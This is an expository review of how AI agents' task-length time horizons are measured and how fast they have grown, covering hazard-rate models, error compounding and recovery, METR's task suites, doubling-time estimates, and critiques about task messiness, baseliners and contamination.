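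An extra hour of human time evidently adds much more risk in some kinds of work than in others. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score in software fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a human under 5 minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take over two hours. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

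Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5, a logistic success curve is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. A fitted Weibull *k* is only a lower limit on the *k* within tasks. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1) but varied the difficulty between tasks, and the fitted *k* was 0.53, in the range that had persuaded Ord.

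The Weibull curve may still predict success rates across a collection of tasks, but a user can't infer from it whether an agent that has worked well for an hour is now less likely to fail.

### What repeated runs and checkpoints can show

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because two runs more often both succeed or both fail when tasks differ a lot in difficulty. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, two one-hour runs of a task carry the same total risk as one two-hour run at the same difficulty. Two runs should then both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rate rises within tasks, a single run should succeed that often on tasks shorter than two hours, and if the hazard rate falls, on tasks longer than two hours.

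Zhao applied this to METR's data and got a result opposite to Ord's revised view. On TH1.1, GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs on one-hour tasks about as often as it would succeed in a single run on 83-minute tasks, which implies a *k* of about 2.2. The 95 percent intervals pointed to a rising hazard rate for all five of the strongest models in the TH1.0 data and for nine of ten in the TH1.1 data. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, they did so for only three of the five TH1.0 models and none of the ten TH1.1 models.

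This method also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, success rates fall steeply with length even when the hazard rate within each task is constant. Researchers usually can't tell from final results whether this is happening. To test the assumption, they need a checkpoint, a fixed point at which someone records whether the run is still correct, and ideally the same task at two lengths.

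Zhao built such a test from chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps, then eight times each at 48 steps with the same first 24. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to 48. In a similar test of gpt-oss-20b with 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 32 percentage points.

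The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of Qwen3-8B's loss of accuracy and about half of gpt-oss-20b's, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting up long tasks may therefore help, provided that someone can verify the intermediate result.

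Within the 48-step runs, errors also accumulated faster in the second half than in the first, at least for some chains. This is direct evidence of a rising hazard rate, but it comes from arithmetic rather than agent work. The experiments show that the assumption about early steps can fail, but whether it does on METR's tasks is unknown. METR could find out by adding checkpoints to tasks that have both a short and a long version.

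### How one error leads to another

A model's earlier mistakes could make it more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this by asking models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a supplied list, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

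The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, including the larger models. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80 percent accuracy or better, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

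*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analyzed 10,664 runs of nine models, most of them from 2024, on four kinds of artificial task. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16 links.

Mittal found that a constant chance of failure per step, or constant hazard rate, described the decline better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last, so the good fit is weak evidence that nothing changes during a run. The drop isn't a clean measure of a rising hazard rate, because the average includes runs that had already gone wrong.

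Mittal blamed the fall in success on the number of steps rather than the amount of text the model had to track, because shortening the history made success fall faster. But shortening it also removes some earlier work that the agent may need. Zhao's result with the longer lists suggests that even a little extra text can do harm.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs on established benchmarks of software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked where each run first went wrong, and the software and command-line runs also had labels for every step. In the software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In the command-line runs, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent.

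Errors clearly cluster, but part of the clustering probably comes from the same mixture problem that affects the success curves. Wrong steps are more common in hard tasks and in weak models' runs, so a step that follows a wrong one is more likely to come from a hard task or a weak model. The jump from 3 to 40 percent therefore overstates how much one error causes the next.

### Whether agents recover

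A model in which any mistake causes failure underestimates how often agents complete software tasks. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 72 percent of software runs that contained a mistake, compared with 19 percent of such runs in command-line work and 30.5 percent overall. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. Software agents usually missed their mistakes while reasoning, but failing tests or error messages exposed them. Command-line agents noticed problems more often but had no comparable way to confirm a fix.

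Other work supports the importance of feedback. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when no error message prompted them, and sometimes left out the last steps of a long procedure. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), 39 to 44 percent of successful runs on 36 tasks included an error that the agent had seen and repaired. This shows that repair is a normal part of success, but it doesn't measure how often agents recover from errors, because it leaves out failed runs.

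Small models recover from errors much less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge runs by Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use over several turns. Between 79 and 96 percent of runs contained errors, depending on the test. Qwen3-8B recovered from 19 percent of its wrong steps and corrected every error in only 14 percent of the runs that had any.

Agents often have information that would expose a mistake but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often such teams recover. The early faults also don't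 show that the hazard rate falls, since a run can continue for a long time after going wrong.

Recovery can affect the horizon as much as the number of mistakes does. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 3 percent of steps, the rate after a correct step in Rahman and colleagues' software runs. If every mistake were fatal, it would have an even chance of completing 23 steps. If it recovers from 72 percent of its mistakes, that rises to about 82 steps. The command-line figures give only about 16 steps, more because of lower recovery than because of the higher error rate. These estimates simplify by treating every mistake as equally recoverable. Raising the software recovery rate from 72 to 86 percent would double the horizon even if the error rate stayed the same.

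## How fast the horizon has grown

METR calculates the growth rate from frontier models only. A model counts as frontier if it had a longer horizon than every earlier model when it came out. METR plots each horizon at the date when the developer first announced the model, and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂ *h* = α + β × (release date).

With dates in days, β is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/β days. Because the line is fitted on a logarithmic scale, a factor-of-two error counts the same for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one.

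Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to 12 frontier models and estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. A rough check using only two of the models gives a similar figure. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, an average of one every 193 days.

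METR calculates the interval with the same bootstrap it uses for single horizons. For each resampled task suite, it recalculates every model's horizon and fits a new line. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the trend may not be a straight line.

The earliest points rely partly on substitute models and assigned scores. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available models and plotted them at the originals' release dates. GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work in METR's scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. Leaving those zeros out makes almost no difference.

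### Horizons by model

The 50% horizons below come mostly from METR's comparison of its two suites. The 80% horizons come from the suite named beside them.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon on TH1.0 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 s | – | – |
| GPT-4, first version | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | – |
| GPT-4, November version | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | – |
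| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 5 min (3–10) | – |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 39 min | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min | 60 min (32–106) | 15 min (TH1.0) |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 min | 121 min (74–201) | 20 min (TH1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min (58–170) | 20 min (TH1.0) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 137 min | 214 min (117–480) | 25 min (TH1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 min | 320 min (170–729) | about 26 min (TH1.0, calculated from its fitted curve) |
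| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | 12 h (5.3–66 h) | about 70 min (TH1.1) |

The figures for Opus 4.6 include METR's correction of March 2026, while the other TH1.1 figures are the original ones from January.

These numbers depend on the version of the analysis. METR has published 50% horizons of 92, 94, 110 and 121 minutes for o3 alone. Opus 4.6 is about the last model that TH1.1 can measure, and its wide interval shows that even this measurement is imprecise. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

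### The estimates of 2025 and January 2026

METR first estimated the trend from nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The horizon seemed to double about every six months, or about every three months using only the 2024 models. The error bars were also very wide because only two models were from 2023. To address this, METR added the SWAA tasks, which extended the trend back to GPT-2. The longer series gave an estimated doubling time of about seven months, which METR announced in March 2025.

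| Published by | Models released | Suite | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to Apr 2025 | TH1.0 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2023 to Apr 2025 | TH1.0 without SWAA | 172 days | 4.4-fold |
| METR, Jan 2026 | 2019 to Nov 2025 | TH1.0 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| METR, Jan 2026 | since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
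| METR, Jan 2026 | since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| METR, Jan 2026 | 2019 to Nov 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 figures for the oldest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, Jan 2026 | since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| METR, Jan 2026 | since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Estimates for 2024 alone based on METR's tasks thus range from about three months in METR's exploratory work to 185 days from Greenblatt, with 143 days in the published paper. Too few frontier models are released in a year to establish a growth rate. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 together, which was based on seven models.

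### Why the start date and the suite change the answer

TH1.1, which changed the task suite in January 2026, left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because it lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent. It also raised the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent.

Using only GPT-2, the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 makes the effect easy to see:

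| Days per doubling | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | 203 | 172 | 189 |
| TH1.1 (GPT-2 from TH1.0) | 222 | 151 | 187 |

A lower estimate of GPT-4's horizon makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterward, but hardly changes total growth. About four fifths of the extra growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 comes from this lower starting point, and the rest from Opus 4.5's longer horizon. The "faster progress" that METR reported in January 2026 therefore largely reflects a lower estimate for a 2023 model. GPT-4's horizon is hard to estimate precisely because it falls in a range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

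Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out a period when the horizon barely grew. On TH1.1, the two versions of GPT-4, released eight months apart, have almost the same horizon. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days on TH1.0 and every 93 days on TH1.1, close to METR's fitted values of 109 and 89 days.

METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different trends. It considers the new suite better overall. The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 matters less than the change of suite. If the correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by 20 percent, the largest reduction for any recent model, there would be about 6.2 doublings since GPT-4 instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be about 5 percent longer.

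### What different growth curves imply

A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means that the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve explained at least 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (*R*² ≥ 0.96), and that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted badly.

If the time horizon had grown by the same number of minutes every year between GPT-2 (2 seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), the first GPT-4 would have had a horizon of 73 minutes, but METR measured about 5 minutes.

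Hyperbolic growth has the form *h* = *a*/(*t*₀ − *t*), where *t*₀ is the date when the horizon becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A hyperbola through the same two models has the opposite problem to the line, because nearly all the growth comes at the end. It would give GPT-4 a horizon of 6 seconds and reach infinity less than a day after o3's release. An AI system could have an infinite horizon if it could do everything that expert people can at the chosen success rate, however long the task. Kwa and colleagues point out that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential.

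If the horizon followed an S-shaped curve, it would grow exponentially at first and then level off at a maximum, but the early part of the curve would contain almost no information about where that maximum is. If the maximum were ten times the present horizon, the present horizon would be 10 percent below the exponential curve. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, which is a factor of two or more. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, so it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its data.

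Milder acceleration is harder to exclude. In a double exponential, for example, the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, and the doubling time shrinks steadily but never reaches zero. When the acceleration is weak, this curve looks almost the same as an ordinary exponential. Kwa and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they expected more parameters to overfit 12 data points, so their comparison rules out one simple hyperbola but not acceleration in general.

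### One trend, a break or continuing acceleration

Several facts favor a single steady trend. The estimated doubling time since 2019 fell only from 207 to 196 days as METR added 2025 models. METR also fitted a trend for 2023 to 2025 without the SWAA tasks, which gave a doubling time of 172 days. That trend, extended back to 2019, agrees with the earlier models within the margin of error. On TH1.0, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 (129 to 211 days) includes the long-run value.

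But o3 was already further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), and on TH1.1 the interval for the doubling time since 2023 has an upper end of 161 days, well below 196. Uncertainty in the human times probably doesn't explain the difference, because none of the variations that ErnestScribbler tried changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of curves. It fitted eight curves to METR's TH1.1 horizons and to three other measures: Epoch AI's capability index, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The data begin around 2023. To test each curve, Epoch AI fitted it to the models released up to a given date, measured its error in predicting the next six months of results, then added another model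 and repeated the process. A flexible curve that merely fits noise will predict those later results poorly.

A single straight line did worse than an alternative on three of the four measures, including time horizons. Across those three, using separate lines for reasoning models and all other models performed best. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 with o1, write out intermediate steps before they answer. They started higher than the other models and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster, and its main conclusions held.

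That is good evidence against one steady rate since 2023, but weaker evidence for an abrupt change, because on each measure several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. METR's own doubling times, which fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the start date moves later, are also consistent with either continuing acceleration or a single break in 2024. A single break would produce this pattern because a line that starts earlier includes more of the slow period.

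One way to separate the two is to check whether growth sped up again after 2024. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic, which had given it extensive access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the measured part of this, a 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI, an index of benchmark scores.

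Time horizons don't show a second speed-up so far. If they had followed the index, their doubling time would have fallen from about three months to about six weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used longer tasks and estimated 3.6 months. The comparison is loose because the tasks are new and the index covers one company. But a break around 2024 followed by a roughly constant growth rate still describes the time-horizon data about as well as anything more complicated.

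At least one specific forecast of continuing acceleration was also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included an accelerating curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 was released with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the curve. Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon about one-ninth of the scenario's figure. Growth could still be accelerating, but less sharply than the curve assumed.

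### What might have caused the speed-up

People most often attribute the faster growth to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. From 2024, developers used much more RL to teach models to carry out long sequences of actions. Kwa and colleagues suggested that this could explain the faster growth, since RL may use computing power more efficiently than the earlier stage of training on text.

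Their reading of failed runs fits the idea. They classified 31 failures by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an o1 agent. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 twice. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks, but recovering from a failed action is the kind of skill that training on whole tasks should improve.

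Progress on WeirdML, Epoch AI's one exception, did not accelerate, and this supports the same conclusion. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't directed their recent RL at such conditions. The other three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL is easy to apply because a computer can check answers automatically. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

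The timing can't isolate RL as the cause, because within a few months developers also began letting models use more computation per answer and produce long written reasoning. For METR's tasks, higher spending per run is probably not the main explanation. In the reply to Ord, the doubling time since 2024 stays at about three months even when a success counts only if it costs less than 1/32 of a person's wage.

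More RL also didn't produce the sudden leap that some people expected. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that RL and larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

Growth in training compute explains the long-run trend in time horizons better than it explains their faster growth since 2024. Kwa and colleagues note that the compute used to train the leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 and doubled every 6 to 10 months, similar to the horizon's doubling time of seven months. Compute alone could explain the horizon's faster growth only if compute had also started growing much faster, or if each doubling of compute had lengthened the horizon by more than before.

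Another possible cause is that AI systems now speed up the research that improves them. Kwa and colleagues expected this effect to become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, so it is unlikely to explain a change in 2024, when the best models had horizons of under an hour. It is much more plausible for the period since October 2025. Mowshowitz reports that METR thinks it probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

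Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links: better models do more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first link is stronger than he had thought if AI labour caused the speed-up, while the last is stronger if RL made progress easier. Anyone who accepts that progress has become faster should therefore raise their estimate of at least one link, although limited computing power for experiments could still weaken the loop later.

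Uneven task difficulty is a less likely cause of the speed-up than it first appears. Growth sped up in 2024, just as the best models' horizons rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Difficulty increases little with task length in that range, so a small improvement in ability can lengthen a model's horizon a lot. But METR's published horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's separate estimates of ability almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), so the models' estimated ability on the suite sped up too.

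### The predicted slowdown

If RL caused the break, the faster growth might be temporary. Developers could quickly multiply their spending on RL while it used a small share of their computing power, but not once it used a large share. Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility of a one-time boost in 2025, but thought RL was more likely to raise the growth rate. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, one forecaster predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time by 2027.

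The first new evidence came within days, when Opus 4.6 appeared with a horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5 onwards, it would have reached 12 hours around the summer. Cotra had calculated in January that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her own median forecast of 24 hours much too conservative. A single model proves little, since the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is about equal to the estimate for Opus 4.5. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is better evidence, and is about half the predicted seven months.

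The slowdown had not arrived by late 2026, so only the part of the prediction about 2027 remains open. The reasoning behind the prediction could still be partly right if the gains from RL did shrink but AI labour began to add to progress and kept the growth rate high.

### Growth of the 80% horizon

The 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon up to early 2025, and METR still describes the two trends as very similar. When both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant while the gap in hours widens. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

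The 80% horizon also trails the 50% horizon by a constant log₂ 5, or 2.3, doublings. With a doubling time of 207 days, the best 80% horizon reaches a given length about 16 months after the best 50% horizon did. The delay is 10 months at 131 days per doubling and 7 months at 89 days. Faster growth therefore shortens the wait for more reliable performance on the same tasks, even if the ratio between the two horizons never improves.

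The most recent models fit this picture less well. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon was about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5, but 11 for Opus 4.5 and 10 for Opus 4.6. If the ratio has really doubled, 80% horizons now trail 50% horizons by one more doubling time. It may not have doubled, because much of the variation between models is probably noise. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its ratio fell from 10 to less than 5. Those failures were real, but a few failures on easy tasks are weak evidence that reliability is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon.

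## How the choice of tasks changes the result

METR's tasks are a small sample of one kind of work, and another group could reasonably have chosen different ones. Different tasks might change how long a given model's horizon is, or how fast horizons grow. If the new tasks are harder and shorten every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, as it does with a uniform error in the human times. The doubling time changes only if newer models improve more or less on the new tasks than on the old ones.

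The length of the measured time horizon clearly depends on which tasks are chosen. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) ranks task selection above every choice in the statistical analysis as a source of uncertainty. The growth rate seems less sensitive to the choice of tasks, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from tasks that a computer can score.

### Messier tasks

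Real work often has unclear goals, changing circumstances and mistakes that are hard to undo. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such properties, which also include a resource that can run out, an opponent who exploits weak play, and no way to check an answer partway through. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of these properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has.

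METR scored its tasks for messiness by counting how many of 16 complications common in real-world work each one had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, so a task with a score of 6 would have a success rate about 32 points lower than an equally long task with a score of 2. The relationship is loose, and messiness explains about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained. It also can't be extended to something like a research paper, because a straight line from the average METR task would subtract between 47 and 96 points, which would often make the success rate negative.

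Progress was about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, with no plateau in the messier half. Doubling times may still differ somewhat, because equal gains in points can require different numbers of doublings. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, a rise from 10 to 50 percent takes 3.9 doublings of the horizon, while a rise from 40 to 80 percent takes 3.2. But a large difference in growth seems unlikely.

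The bigger limitation is that even the messier half is fairly tidy, so the comparison provides little evidence about work with a score of 12. The researchers also chose properties they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time. They warn that this choice probably exaggerates the effect of messiness, and that the scores may predict the results of much later models less well.

Kwa and colleagues also tried making a single task messier. The original task was to find a fact in a named report within a collection. In the new version, folders had random numbers for names, files had names like "final", and the question no longer named the report. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34 to 50 percent. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed.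 Without the name, it searched more broadly. This is only one task, but it suggests that what slows people down may not be what makes a task hard for an AI agent.

### Unrealistic tasks and too few baseliners

Witkin's critique of METR's chart, *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model had succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its headline result. The figure is hard to interpret because messier tasks also tend to be longer, which explains part of the low success rate, and because the models tested are now old. But Witkin is right that METR's headline result comes from tasks tidier than most engineers' work.

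METR did not comment on the essay before it was published, but its *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa's response to critics in general, addresses many of the same points. Kwa agreed that the tasks are unusually self-contained, well defined and tidy. He also identified a possible bias that could affect the growth rate. METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If its staff predict this well, the suite will contain a disproportionate share of tasks on which models are about to improve quickly.

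Witkin objected even more strongly to the human completion times. METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the suite has only about three successful human attempts per HCAST task. METR also paid baseliners by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly, and it gave the speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Kwa accepted that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners. He defended the small samples because of the cost of collecting more, and said that the slope of the long-run trend had always mattered more than any model's exact horizon.

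In the most important part of the essay, Witkin answered that defence by arguing that experts in the right field would probably save little time on short tasks but a lot on long ones, so using their times would reduce the growth rate as well as the level. In his example, a task that takes a baseliner five hours takes an expert one hour. If the error grew smoothly from nothing on METR's shortest tasks to a factor of five on its longest, the range of task lengths would shrink from about 13 doublings to 10.7, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 8.5 months. Horizons would still grow 2.7-fold a year.

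The little evidence available points the other way. METR's baseliners were slowest relative to the annotated times on the easiest SWE-bench Verified issues, and the maintainers of METR's own repository had their smallest advantage on the issue that took a contractor longest. Using the times of people who know the code would therefore shorten the easy tasks most and make growth look faster. But these comparisons cover only ten issues and concern familiarity with a codebase rather than expertise in a field, so Witkin could still be right about expertise.

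He also suspected that models had seen many of the answers in training. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in METR's suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR later recalculated horizons without the 34 tasks in TH1.1 that it lists as public, and most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent. Widespread memorization of those tasks therefore probably had little effect on the results, but the recalculation may not have excluded every task whose solution is online.

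### How a few tasks can move a horizon

One model was an exception to that result. Without the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
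| Get a model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorized them, and noted that the model is generally strong at tasks that involve raising a score. The improvement is probably genuine, but several hours of the model's time horizon depend on a handful of tasks of one type.

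*How to game the METR plot* describes a case in the opposite direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. There were only six tasks of that length, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post speculates that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, that decision shortened the model's measured horizon for software work in general.

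Average scores give a rough idea of how much one task affects the horizon. According to a comment on the post, Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent across METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70 percent, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. If all 170 tasks counted equally, the five-point gap would equal eight or nine tasks, and each extra task solved would lengthen the horizon by about 9 percent.

HCAST includes a short public description of every task, so a developer who wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate similar practice tasks. The post did not accuse anyone of doing this to look good on the chart. Developers have their own reasons to train models on programming and machine learning, and the effect on the chart is similar whatever the motive. Kwa argued that any task a program can score can also be used for training, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies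 do to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

Training on METR-like tasks raises the measured horizons, but it changes their growth rate only if its effect increases from one model to the next. For example, if horizons on work that nobody trains for doubled every seven months, and training lengthened horizons on METR-like tasks by a further 50 percent each year, the measured doubling time would be 5.2 months. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how large this effect is, but the possibility of it is probably the best reason to doubt that horizons on other work have grown as fast as METR's recent trend.

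The post's claim that the exponential trend is nearly a tautology is weaker. Its author showed that average scores alone are enough to reproduce the trend, and attributed this to the logistic curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves also give an exponential. METR chose to spread its task lengths fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the roughly steady rise in models' average scores is a fact about AI progress. If scores had stopped rising for a year, the horizon would have stopped growing too.

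### Horizons in other fields

The most direct way to test whether the trend depends on METR's tasks is to measure horizons on tasks from other sources. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores. Where scores for single tasks or groups of tasks were available, METR fitted success curves much as it does for its own suite, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that the success curve had a steepness of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own suite, the horizons estimated this way were usually within 25 percent of those from the full method.

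Science questions, mathematics contests and programming problems gave results close to METR's, with horizons that ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a gap of that size is a lag of 21 to 27 months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since they occurred in more than 75 percent of the failures examined on one of these benchmarks. But agents also did badly on a web benchmark where they could read the page's code instead of viewing the page.

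Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. If the software drove for an hour without the human taking over, METR counted that as success on an hour-long task. The data came from Tesla owners, who may use the software only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. The result is therefore weak evidence about self-driving as a whole, but it suggests that time horizons don't double every few months in every domain.

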